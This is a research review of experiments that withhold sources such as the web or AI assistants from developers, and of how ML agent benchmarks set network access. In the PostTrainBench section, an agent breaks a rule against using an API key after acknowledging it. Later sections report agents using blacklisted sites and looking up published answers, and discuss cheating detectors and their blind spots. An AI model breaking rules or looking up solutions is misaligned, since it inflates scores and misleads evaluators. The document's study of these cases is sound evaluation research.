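Some researchers have withheld a source of information from programmers to see what they can still do, as an evaluator does by blocking an agent's internet access. These experiments can show how much people need a source, which surveys and logs can't. But most of the participants were programmers in general rather than machine learning engineers, and in recent experiments researchers usually withheld AI assistants and left the web open.

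### Android developers limited to one source

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment, first published as *You Get Where You're Looking for*, that gave 54 Android developers access to different sources. One group could open only Android's official documentation, another only Stack Overflow, and a third could use only two books. The fourth group could use any website as well as the books. Everyone had taken a course in Android development or had at least a year's experience, but 89% were students and only eight worked as Android programmers.

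Each person received a half-built app and four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes per task. Every task had a secure and an insecure solution. For example, a programmer asked to store a user's password on the phone could save it where only the app could read it, or where other apps could read it too. The researchers did not mention security when they introduced the study, and they had checked that every source contained a secure answer to each task.

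| Permitted source | Tasks with working code | Working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Two books | 66% | 27 of 37 (73%) |
| Free choice | Just over half | 19 of 29 (66%) |
| Official documentation | 40% | 18 of 21 (86%) |

The Stack Overflow group wrote more working code than the documentation group, but less of it was secure. Both differences were statistically significant. People with only the documentation or the books could often explain what the app needed to do, and some sketched the solution in pseudocode, but they couldn't write code that ran. People with Stack Overflow found code that ran, although some didn't understand it. Of the 41 relevant discussions that participants opened, 20 contained code ready to copy, and in 10 of those 20, all the code was insecure.

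Stack Overflow and the documentation look equally good if we count the solutions that both worked and were secure. Each of those groups produced 18, from about the same number of attempts, and the book group produced 27. The security percentages cover only working solutions, and the people who got their code to run with just the documentation may have been the stronger programmers.

The free-choice group could use all the sources the other groups had, yet it finished fewer tasks than the Stack Overflow or book group. With only about 13 people in each group, this may be chance. Time pressure could also explain it, because these participants spent some time reading the documentation and then often copied code from Stack Overflow as the limit approached. An agent with a short time limit could also waste time on the open web, so more access may not always raise its score.

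The 14 professional programmers in the sample finished a median of three tasks, compared with two for the others, but their solutions were no more secure. Professional experience therefore didn't protect people from bad snippets. An ML engineer could make a similar mistake by copying code that gets training to run but leaks test data into it, making the model seem more accurate than it is.

An agent in a sandbox with only saved documentation has the same source as the group that produced the least working code. However, a language model trained on forum answers may have less trouble than the students did turning documentation into code.

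### Trials of AI assistants on set tasks and at work

More recent experiments give or withhold AI assistants. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) asked developers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as quickly as possible. Developers with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without. But this is a small, common exercise, and *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

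Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task, typical of a large company. Three AI features cut the time spent on the task by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide. The researchers warn that the result may not apply to other tools or later versions.

Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran field trials of GitHub Copilot with 4,867 developers doing their normal work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. The trials counted each pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a project's code, as a task. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise such counts without making anyone more productive. For example, a developer who splits one change into two pull requests would seem to have done twice as much.

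### Experienced developers in repositories they knew

Becker and colleagues at METR, which tests AI systems, avoided the problem of counting output by fixing each task before deciding whether the developer could use AI. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real bug reports and feature requests that they wanted to work on and that should each take no more than about two hours. For most of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI.

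On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but not generative AI. METR's trial therefore compared AI plus web search with web search alone.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been quite small. Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%.

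The researchers adjusted this estimate for the difficulty of the tasks. Before each coin flip, the developer had forecast how long the task would take without AI. The researchers then fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time the task took, F is the forecast, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε is the remaining error. Since β is a difference between logarithms, AI multiplies the expected time by about e^β, and a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The raw averages show a larger slowdown of 34%, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

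#### Less time searching and reading

Most developers recorded their screens. The researchers labelled the developers' activity in 128 of these recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds, and kept 74 that had no serious problems. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. Instead, they spent time writing prompts, waiting for output (about 4%) and checking it (about 9%). They were also idle somewhat more often.

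The drop in reading and searching is measured as a share of time on tasks that took longer, so the drop in minutes was probably smaller. It doesn't show how much developers used the web, or that they needed less information, since they also had to read what the AI wrote. Their repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code, so some of what they read was probably the project's own code, which an agent could also read offline.

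Becker and colleagues also report that AI slowed developers more on tasks that needed few outside resources, such as documentation. This makes sense if people who know a project well go online mainly for reminders, rather than to learn or clarify something, since reminders take only seconds and leave AI little time to save. But the paper describes the ratings inconsistently. Developers rated each task from 1, if they needed extensive documentation, to 3, if they could do it from memory, yet the researchers say they treated ratings above 2 as a high need for resources. If they analysed the ratings that way, the result is the opposite of the one they report.

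Developers' comments support the reported result. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically at certain points) estimated that the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Developers also said AI was less useful in parts of the code they knew very well. Separate ratings of how familiar each task was are consistent with these comments.

Some of the participants build ML software. The paper's acknowledgments include, for example, Alan Akbik, who created Flair, a language-processing library. But an engineer sorting customer messages with a model she has never used is less familiar with her tools than someone who has maintained a library for years. AI would probably help her more than it helped METR's participants, and documentation and forum answers might also help her more.

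### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as more open-source developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so either group may have had no speedup.

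METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers avoided working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks are probably those on which AI saves the most time, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured.

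The lower pay of $50 an hour probably also discouraged some people. Developers who used agents found it hard to report how long a task took, because they often did something else while the agent worked.

Developers' reluctance to give up AI doesn't prove that it makes them faster. In the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study ended, although AI had slowed the group down. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to keep using it even if it doesn't save time.

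### Two studies from 2026

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, published in October 2026, uses a task much closer to ML engineering, adapted from a take-home test that an organisation had given to applicants for a data scientist job. Participants received a workplace dataset and a deliberately vague request, and had to design and build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The job applicants had several days and no AI. The study's participants had AI, and their completeness scores ranged from 0 to 100%, with a median of 50%.

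Participants then improved a plan and evaluated a notebook without AI. These tasks can show what people can do alone after using AI, but comparing them with the main task wouldn't show how much AI helped, because the work is different. To measure that, researchers would have to ask some people to build the same model without AI.

*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) compares work with and without AI, but on mathematics. Participants rewrote proofs in a form that a computer can check. AI had no statistically significant effect on the time they took, and its effect depended heavily on the problem. Five participants did most of the work themselves and used AI for small completions or to find existing results they could build on, while another left most of the proof to AI. The average effect is weak evidence of AI's value as a source of information, because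 only some participants used it mainly to look things up.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Researchers can also study what happens when a source disappears for reasons outside their control. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that such natural experiments are more realistic than trials but less controlled.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study more than 36,000 GitHub users. They measured how the activity of users in Italy changed from Monday to Thursday of the week before the ban to the same four days of the week after. They then subtracted the change among users in Austria, France and Spain over the same period, to remove effects common to all four countries.

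The ban had no significant effect on whether Italian users produced any code or similar output on a given day. Their chance of closing an issue fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the 1.4% average. But among users who created their accounts in 2017 or later, the chance of producing any output rose by 1.9 points from an average of 23.4%, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. The rise in output was only weakly significant and shrank after two days.

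Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave less experienced people faulty code whose errors they struggled to spot. They cite research in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have been a distraction. The result concerns ChatGPT as it was in spring 2023, and the age of a GitHub account is a rough guide to experience, since a veteran programmer may have joined late.

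The ban also left developers with many alternatives. GitHub Copilot and rival chatbots still worked, and searches for VPNs, which can get around such a block, jumped in Italy. The study therefore measures the effect of losing easy access to one of many sources for a few days.

*Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) also used government bans but found that access to ChatGPT increased activity. Countries with access had more uploads of code, more repositories and more active developers per 100,000 people. These totals can rise because new people start programming, even if existing developers produce no more. Governments that block ChatGPT, such as those of China and Russia, also restrict other parts of the internet. The study's statistical methods were meant to make the comparison fairer, but they may not remove every difference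 between countries.

An outage of an AI service could be a better test than a ban, because developers would have no time to prepare. But its effect would last only hours, and researchers would need detailed records to see whether people switched to another assistant, searched the web or waited. Such studies seem to be rare. An outage at PyPI or Hugging Face would be even more relevant to ML engineers, since it would show how much work stops when they can't download packages or model weights, though files they had already cached would hide part of the effect.

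### Why the results differ

The trials of AI assistants seem to contradict each other, but they differ in several ways that could change the result.

| Trial | Work | AI tools | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Small new program | GitHub Copilot, by early 2023 | 55.8% faster |
| Paradis and colleagues | Set task at Google | Google's own, summer 2024 | About 21% less time |
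| Cui and colleagues | Normal work at three companies | GitHub Copilot | 26% more pull requests |
| Becker and colleagues | Tasks in familiar repositories | Early 2025 | 19% more time |
| METR, returning developers | Tasks in their own projects | Late 2025 | 18% less time |
| METR, new developers | Tasks in their own projects | Late 2025 | 4% less time |

Familiarity with the code probably explains part of the gap between the first trial and METR's. Someone writing a new program has a lot to look up, whereas METR's developers knew their projects well and often had unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. But the developers in Cui and colleagues' study were also doing their normal work, presumably in code they knew, and they seemed to benefit. Their result may differ from METR's partly because Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, while METR measured time on tasks defined beforehand.

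Better tools may explain why METR's returning developers went from a slowdown to a likely speedup. However, only ten of the original 16 returned, and both trials have wide confidence intervals. Better tools also can't explain the whole pattern, because the oldest trial in the table found the largest benefit.

Evaluators face the same issue when they compare an agent's performance with and without the web. The difference will depend on how well the model already knows the libraries and on whether they measure finished tasks, time or quality. A single figure for the value of web access would therefore apply only to one model and one set of tasks.

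### The whole internet

None of these experiments shows how an ML engineer would perform without the internet. METR's developers could still search the web when they couldn't use AI, and Italian developers lost only ChatGPT. None of the trials directly compares a chatbot with web search, so they also can't show how much of the web an engineer could give up if she kept her assistant.

Only the book group in the Android experiment had to work without the web. Its code worked about as well as the Stack Overflow group's and was more secure. This suggests that good saved material can replace much of the web for a short task. But the researchers knew the four tasks in advance and had checked that the books covered them. An evaluator can also check that saved material covers an agent's tasks, but an engineer rarely knows in advance which errors she will run into.

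The experiments also don't show how much developers depend on artifacts such as pretrained weights, and nobody had to fine-tune a classifier without them. The Android developers received a working programming environment and a half-built app, and METR's participants had worked on their projects for years, so most of them had presumably installed what they needed.

When a source is blocked, people also keep what they have already learned from it. Everyone in the Stack Overflow group had used the site before, and some people in the other groups surely had too. Blocking a source for an afternoon therefore measures only the value of looking things up during that time, and the same is true of disconnecting an agent from the internet.

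Researchers could test this directly by giving ML engineers realistic tasks on unpublished data and separately varying their access to web pages, AI assistants and downloads. They would need about four times as many tasks as METR used, or roughly a thousand, to compare the effect of AI with and without web access as precisely as METR measured the overall effect of AI. They would also need engineers willing to work offline, who could be harder to find than people willing to give up AI. Some agent benchmarks ask human experts to attempt ML tasks, but mainly to provide a score for comparison.

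Such an experiment is much easier to run with agents. An evaluator can run the same agent on the same task many times under different sandbox settings, and each run can start with no memory of the others. An agent also won't hold back the tasks it would rather do with a connection, as METR's developers did. The results would show how much each setting affects that agent, but evaluators would still need evidence from engineers to decide which setting matches engineers' work.

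## What current ML evaluations allow agents to use

Experiments with people usually withhold one source and leave the rest of the web open. Evaluators of AI agents have to decide whether to allow each source, and five evaluations on ML and research tasks make very different choices.

MLE-bench's 75 tasks come from finished Kaggle competitions. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) requires agents to replicate 20 papers from a leading ML conference and write all the code themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides a base language model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, and the agent has to train it to do well on a particular test.

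The other two evaluations cover research more broadly. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) gives agents a science paper and a follow-up idea from one of the paper's authors. Only three of the 15 papers are about ML for science, and most of the others come from fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026) has 75 tasks taken from real sessions in which researchers worked with AI agents.

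| | MLE-bench | PaperBench | PostTrainBench | Into the Unknown | ARE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet and web search | Evaluator's choice; no viewing of solutions | Open, except a blacklist for each paper | Open | Open | Open if the original session had it |
| Packages | Useful ones preinstalled | Evaluator's choice | No restriction | Available online | Those present in the original session |
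| Pretrained models | Depends on internet access | Available online; evaluator supplies credentials | Agent may train only the given base model | Available online | Supplied in the worked example |
| Calls to other models | Not allowed | Keys supplied for necessary services | Only to score the trained model | Set by each task | Set by each task |
| Time | 24 hours | No limit | 10 hours | No limit | 30 minutes to 48 hours |
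| Hardware | One A10 GPU | No limit | One H100 GPU | Eight H200 GPUs for six papers; processors only for nine | One to four GPUs for eight tasks; processors only for 67 |
| Human comparison | Kaggle leaderboards | ML PhDs on three papers | Models trained by companies' own teams | None | None |

The time and hardware listed for MLE-bench are what Chan and colleagues used in their own experiments, and other teams may choose differently.

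### Who decides about the network

MLE-bench has no fixed rule on internet access. Chan and colleagues ask anyone who runs it to report whether the agent had access, along with the hardware, the running time and the software around the model. Their standard instructions forbid agents to view other people's solutions but don't mention the internet or package installation. The paper describes the processors, memory and disk of its own containers, but not their network connection. The agent software in these containers called language models on the providers' servers, so the containers presumably had some connection, though it may have reached only those servers.

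Two teams can therefore both report an MLE-bench score even if only one team's agent could download DistilBERT. This difference could matter a great deal in one of the 75 competitions, which asks for a classifier that detects insults in social comments, a task very similar to sorting customer messages. The original training set has fewer than 4,000 comments, so an agent without pretrained weights would have to train a model from scratch on little data.

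Looking things up on the web probably matters less in MLE-bench than at work, because Chan and colleagues chose competitions that agents could attempt without it. They left out any that required data from sites other than Kaggle, and they checked that each description was complete enough to understand without the discussion forum or other outside material. Few requests from an employer are that complete, so a test of web access on these 75 tasks would probably underestimate how much it helps an engineer.

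Agents in PaperBench can browse the internet, but each paper has a blacklist that includes the authors' own code and any other replications online. Everything else remains available, including documentation, forums, package registries and model hubs, so this is much closer to an engineer's normal access than a closed network would be. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs afterwards instead of blocking the listed sites, and gave a score of zero to the 10 runs out of 646 that had used one.

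Lee and colleagues regard searching the literature and reading technical documentation as essential to research. They left the internet open because the original authors knew of no published work that had already carried out the follow-up ideas. Agents could use the search tool that came with their software or fetch pages with a command. Rank and colleagues also left the internet open, although the tests that their agents prepare a model for are public. They rely on rules about how agents use what they find, such as a ban on training with the test questions.

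### Packages, data and pretrained models

Agents benefit most from an open network when the evaluator supplies little else. MLE-bench agents start with a prepared dataset, but PostTrainBench agents get no training data, starter code or suggested settings, so they have to find or make their own.

Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma 3, a small Google model, to write Python functions. The agent searched the web for a public dataset of programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove examples that overlapped with the test. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, timed out and left less than four of the ten hours it had for the task. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training, but then the program that ran the model gave an error because a file, `preprocessor_config.json`, was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needed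 the file because the model also handles images, and downloaded it from Hugging Face. After another round of training, the model solved 37.3% of the test problems, up from none.

Much like the engineer in the earlier example, the agent in this run used the network to look for data, fetch artifacts and fix an error. It seems to have diagnosed the missing file without a search, which suggests that the download mattered more than documentation at that point. Without a connection, it would have needed a local copy of the file.

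PaperBench and Into the Unknown both start from a published paper. PaperBench forbids agents to look at the paper's code, to test whether they can build complex experiments from scratch. Into the Unknown puts the paper's code and data in the agent's workspace before the agent starts, since scientists often build directly on earlier work. An engineer adapting a published model for a product would normally use the original code if it was available.

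Starace and colleagues also ask evaluators to supply credentials for necessary online services, such as Hugging Face, because they don't want to test whether an agent can open an account. These credentials can let agents use gated models, which they couldn't do with internet access alone.

#### Calls to other models

MLE-bench bans agents from asking another language model for help. Most developers now use one, but an agent probably loses less from the ban than a person would because it is itself a language model.

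PostTrainBench gives agents an API key for OpenAI's models because two of its seven tests use one of those models to grade answers. A rule in the evaluation script forbids any other use of the key. Without this rule, agents would be free to have a stronger model write their training examples. Rank and colleagues report one run in which an agent acknowledged the rule and then broke it hours later. They think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

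### Restoring a researcher's workspace

For ARE-bench, Lin and colleagues recruited researchers and collected records of their sessions with AI agents, along with all the files. For each task, they chose one request from the researcher and restored the project to its state just before the agent answered.

Each workspace was rebuilt by replaying the recorded changes up to that point, without tidying up, so it can include old drafts and the remains of failed attempts. The average workspace has 41 files. The environment contains the packages that were present at the time, and it has network access if the original did. The agent also gets a summary of the researcher's earlier requests that still apply, about ten on average. It passes a task only if its work meets every item on a checklist, which has 15.6 items on average.

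Lin and colleagues drop a request if they can't recover a package or other dependency that the task needs. This makes the remaining tasks reliable, but it probably also removes some of the projects that are hardest to install, where an engineer would most need an issue tracker.

#### An interrupted training run

In one task, a researcher asked an agent to reproduce a paper's method for matching photographs to a 3D scene. Training had started, but one part of the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) stayed at zero, and each step took about 28 seconds. The researcher wanted the agent to fix the problems and continue training without departing from the paper's method.

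The tested agent gets the unfinished code, the paper, the training log, the full dataset and two sets of pretrained weights. It has one GPU with at least 80 GB of memory and a four-hour time limit. It can use the internet and install missing packages with pip.

The restoration is approximate. The session's records did not include every package version, so Lin and colleagues installed a fixed set of compatible ones. They also chose a fixed version of the source code for one pretrained model and restored the dataset from public sources, with no guarantee that every file matches the original.

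The agent also uses the current internet, so any package it adds may be newer than the researcher's session. The researcher decided to write the method from scratch because the paper's official repository held only a README file. If the code has been released since then, an agent with internet access could download it, which would make the task much easier. Lin and colleagues check that the instructions and workspace contain nothing from after the request, but that check doesn't cover the web. A frozen mirror would solve the problem, but someone would have had to save the relevant pages and packages at the time of the session.

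Lin and colleagues compare two attempts at this task. Both got training running again, but one met all 20 checklist items and the other met 16. The weaker attempt changed parts of the method, including how it measured the distance between features. Both agents had the paper with the correct method in their workspace, so better web access would probably not have prevented these errors.

#### What the scores measure

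The best of seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 66.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9%, and the other five each passed less than 40%. Requirements from the project's history and files caused many of the failures. When Lin and colleagues counted only the requested deliverables and general professional standards, three of the weaker models each passed about 69% of tasks. When they also counted requirements from earlier requests and workspace material, those models passed between 28% and 40%.

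For these tasks, information in the project itself seems to matter a great deal, because an agent can't find a researcher's earlier decisions on the web. This fits the heavy use of internal code search at Google.

ARE-bench is less informative about how much agents need packages and models. Only eight of its 75 tasks use a GPU. Data and environment work, which includes installing packages and obtaining models, accounts for 45 of the 1,173 checklist items. It had the highest average pass rate of the seven research stages, at 86%. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because an agent can see directly whether an installation has worked. Another likely reason is that the researchers had already restored most of what the agent needed. Setup was one of the harder topics on Stack Overflow, where nobody had prepared the environment for the people asking.

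Lin and colleagues do not report how many tasks have network access. The overall scores combine tasks with and without a connection, and readers can't separate them. Even if they could, comparing the two groups would not measure how much network access helps, because the tasks differ in other ways.

Each ARE-bench task uses the network setting of the machine where the researcher's agent worked. A researcher whose agent had no connection could still have looked something up and pasted it into the next request, so ARE-bench reproduces the agent's working conditions more closely than the researcher's. Its participants are researchers, not ML engineers in companies, and Lin and colleagues warn that they may overrepresent certain projects and tools.

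### Time, hardware and changed rules

Longer time limits help agents only if they use the time. In MLE-bench, GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of competitions with 24 hours and in 11.8% with 100 hours. In PostTrainBench, agents reached about 10 to 12% after one hour, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models, and Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. PostTrainBench also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before ten hours.

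Lee and colleagues gave agents open internet access, ample hardware and no time limit, and restarted them up to five times if they had not finished. Median run time ranged from 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol to 19.5 hours for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and GPT-5.6 Sol met more of the scientists' conditions. None of the 135 papers that nine agents wrote met all the conditions. The agents had ample time and resources, so a lack of either is unlikely to explain the failures. The most common problems included papers that did not match their code and numbers that contradicted the agents' own records.

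Researchers who use an existing evaluation often change its rules to save money. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a subset of PaperBench and limits agents to one hour, on the grounds that the standard agents improved little after that. It also uses PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades whether the code looks correct without running it. An agent can therefore do well even if its packages would not install or its script would crash because a library had renamed an argument.

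Scores on the two versions of PaperBench differ widely. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, while the best agent that Starace and colleagues tested on the full version scored 21.0%. Across papers, o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.48. Lin and colleagues cite a model card in which the Qwen team reports 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max on Code-Dev, using a simple agent program called BasicAgent. Repeating that figure as a PaperBench score without naming the version would make it seem that the model can replicate almost all of the research.

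*TrainExplorer* (2026) instead keeps PostTrainBench's limits of ten hours and one GPU with 80 GB of memory. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 32.9% there, and Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original study, scored 23.2%. The shared limits make the comparison more useful, but the web changed in the months between the studies. By November, an agent could in principle read Rank and colleagues' account of which training methods earlier agents had used. An evaluation with an open network can therefore become easier over time even if its written rules stay the same.

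### Humans under different rules

MLE-bench compares agents with people who had already competed on Kaggle. The two groups worked under different conditions:

| | Kaggle competitors | Agents in MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Often weeks or months | 24 hours |
| Feedback | Often up to five scored submissions a day | Unlimited checks of the file format, but no score |
| Hardware | A free 16 GB GPU, often with their own machines | One 24 GB GPU |
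| Other people's notebooks | Could start from public ones | Disqualified if their code is too similar to a leading one |
| Technology | What existed at the time | Often newer |

Most of these differences favour the human competitors. A daily score on held-out data shows which ideas work, and a public notebook can save days of preparation. But an agent may know methods invented after the competition. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, which depends partly on network access. If the sandbox allows downloads, an agent can fine-tune a model released years after the competition closed. If it doesn't, the agent can't do this, but it may also lack the pretrained models that the competitors used.

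A medal in MLE-bench therefore shows that an agent's result would have ranked highly in the original competition, but not that the agent would outperform the people below that rank if they had the same one-day limit, tools and rules.

Starace and colleagues recruited ML PhDs for their comparison. On three papers, the PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. The PhDs' score is the best of three attempts, which is usually higher than a typical attempt. Chan and colleagues found that extra attempts can also help agents substantially. Their o1-preview agent won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each, and at least one medal in 34.1% with eight attempts at each. A fair comparison would count attempts by people and agents in the same way. Three papers are also too few to say much about ML research in general.

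PostTrainBench compares the agents' models with instruction-tuned versions released by companies such as Google, which score 51.1% on average. The agents' scores are lower, which is unsurprising because expert teams built the companies' models with far more computing power, often thousands of GPU hours. However, the companies wanted models that could do many things, while each agent prepared its model for a single test. This probably explains how an agent's version of Gemma 3 reached 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. A human engineer with ten hours, one GPU and the same narrow goal might do better than either, but PostTrainBench did not test this.

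Rank and colleagues report that RE-Bench, an earlier evaluation of open-ended ML research tasks, also has human baselines. Human baselines make an evaluation more informative if people and agents get the same time, hardware and online sources.

Neither ARE-bench nor Into the Unknown has a human comparison group. The scientists who set the conditions in Into the Unknown know their subject well, but nobody has yet carried out the projects, so it is unclear how often a person would meet every condition at the first attempt. In ARE-bench, the researchers could reply to their agent, reject its work and ask for changes, an advantage the tested agents lack. Lin and colleagues found that this feedback often revealed requirements the researcher had not stated earlier, which the tested agent has to infer without being able to ask.

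### Testing one setting at a time

Chan and colleagues ran the same GPT-4o agent on the same competitions and changed only the hardware. The agent won medals in 8.7% of them with one GPU, 9.1% with none and 10.2% with two. In the logs they read, it never tried to use the second GPU.

The lack of a clear difference shows that this agent made little use of GPUs, not that GPUs are useless for ML engineering. Similarly, an agent that seldom searches the web would score about the same with and without a connection, but a later model that searches more could show a clear difference.

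The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect. The standard errors were 0.5 points for the usual setup and 1.0 for the one without a GPU, so a difference would have to be about 2.2 points, or a quarter of the usual setup's score, to be distinguishable from chance. A test of network access with the same number of runs would have the same weakness.

Evaluators also have to run the models they compare in the same agent software. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own Codex software and 7.7% with OpenCode, an open-source alternative, though the OpenCode score comes from a single run. Each program has its own tools, sometimes including web search, so part of such a gap could come from access to information. In ARE-bench, GPT-6.1 Sol ran in Codex and the other six models in Claude Code, so its lead may partly reflect the software.

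None of these experiments varied network access. Varying it would be fairly simple in MLE-bench, because each task already comes with its data. In PostTrainBench, disconnecting the agent would also remove its only ready source of training data, so the result would mostly reflect the missing data. The evaluator would first have to copy a broad selection of datasets into the sandbox.

Rank and colleagues estimate that running Claude Opus 4.6 once on all 28 combinations of base model and test costs up to about $1,600 for the GPU and the model together. Three repetitions under one additional network setting would therefore cost up to about $4,800, which is manageable for a large laboratory but considerable for a university group.

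An evaluator with enough resources could compare three versions of each task. The first would have no internet connection and only preinstalled packages. The second would add frozen mirrors of a package registry and a model hub, and the third would also add saved documentation and forum pages. Comparing scores on the first two versions would show how much the mirrors help, and comparing the second and third would show how much the saved pages help. Because all the copies would date from the same day, another team could repeat the test a year later under the same conditions.

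## Why evaluators restrict the network

Most engineers work with an open network, but some evaluators restrict it for agents. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) reports that CAISI's agents used the internet mostly to install packages. CAISI still decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline, but agents in its cybersecurity evaluations can install packages and visit approved sites.

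Evaluators restrict network access to keep agents from finding published solutions, to make repeated runs comparable, and to protect other organisations' computers. In ML tasks, a closed network also cuts agents off from model weights and datasets, so a milder restriction is preferable where it works.

### Published solutions to public tasks

Solutions to many of MLE-bench's competitions are public on Kaggle or GitHub. Chan and colleagues ban agents from viewing them and use two automatic checks to enforce the ban. In one, a language model reads the agent's logs and code for signs that the agent wrote its predictions by hand, asked another model for help, or tried to get data or code without authorisation.

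A plagiarism detector called Dolos compares the submitted code with 50 leading notebooks from the same competition. Dolos ignores the names of variables and functions and measures how many sequences of 23 code tokens two files share. If the similarity to any notebook exceeds 60%, Chan and colleagues disqualify the submission and have a person review it.

Chan and colleagues ran both checks on the medal-winning submissions and found no violations. The log check flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as written by hand, but human reviewers found that none of them were. False alarms only take up reviewers' time, but a missed lookup inflates the score, and the paper doesn't estimate how many lookups the checks miss. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they can hardly detect an agent that borrows a winner's general strategy and writes its own code. It is also unclear whether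 their containers had network access, so the checks may have found no violations because the agents couldn't reach the solutions.

### How often agents find the answers

Most measurements of answer lookup, which researchers often call "search-time contamination", come from agents that answer exam-style questions. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three Perplexity search agents and counted a question as affected if the agent's sources included a copy of the question set on Hugging Face. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues used medical questions, which exam-preparation sites copy widely, and had a language model judge whether the pages an agent opened contained the answer.

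CAISI's tests are closer to ML engineering because the agents run commands. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025) counts only runs that succeeded because of the lookup, and describes its figures as lower bounds. The table also includes the PaperBench runs that used a blacklisted site.

| Study | Tasks | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 hard questions | Questions with a copy of the test among the sources | About 3.4% |
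| Han and colleagues | SimpleQA, short factual questions | Same | About 1% |
| Wang and colleagues | MedMCQA, Indian medical entrance exams | Questions whose answer the agent found | About 24% |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 questions from MedQA, US medical licensing exams | Questions whose answer Gemini Deep Research found | 60% |
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench, hacking challenges | Runs solved by lookup | At least 0.3% |
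| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified, bugs in open-source libraries | Runs solved by lookup | At least 0.1% |
| Starace and colleagues | PaperBench, replication of ML papers | Runs that used a blacklisted site | 1.5% |

The shares differ partly because the researchers counted different things. An agent can open a page that contains the answer without scoring any higher. Gemini Deep Research scored 99% on the 100 MedQA questions with search and 97% without it, so search could add little. Looking up answers probably raises scores more on tasks the agent can't yet do, which are usually the ones evaluators care about most.

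When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Only one question in thirty on Humanity's Last Exam was affected, so the overall score would change by at most half a percentage point. Even that can affect a ranking, since leading models sometimes differ by only a point or two.

Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, but this figure is less certain. It seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The main agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the subset for which its searches returned no sites linked to benchmarks, but the two sets may differ in difficulty. The researchers also detected an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, so direct copying could explain at most about two points.

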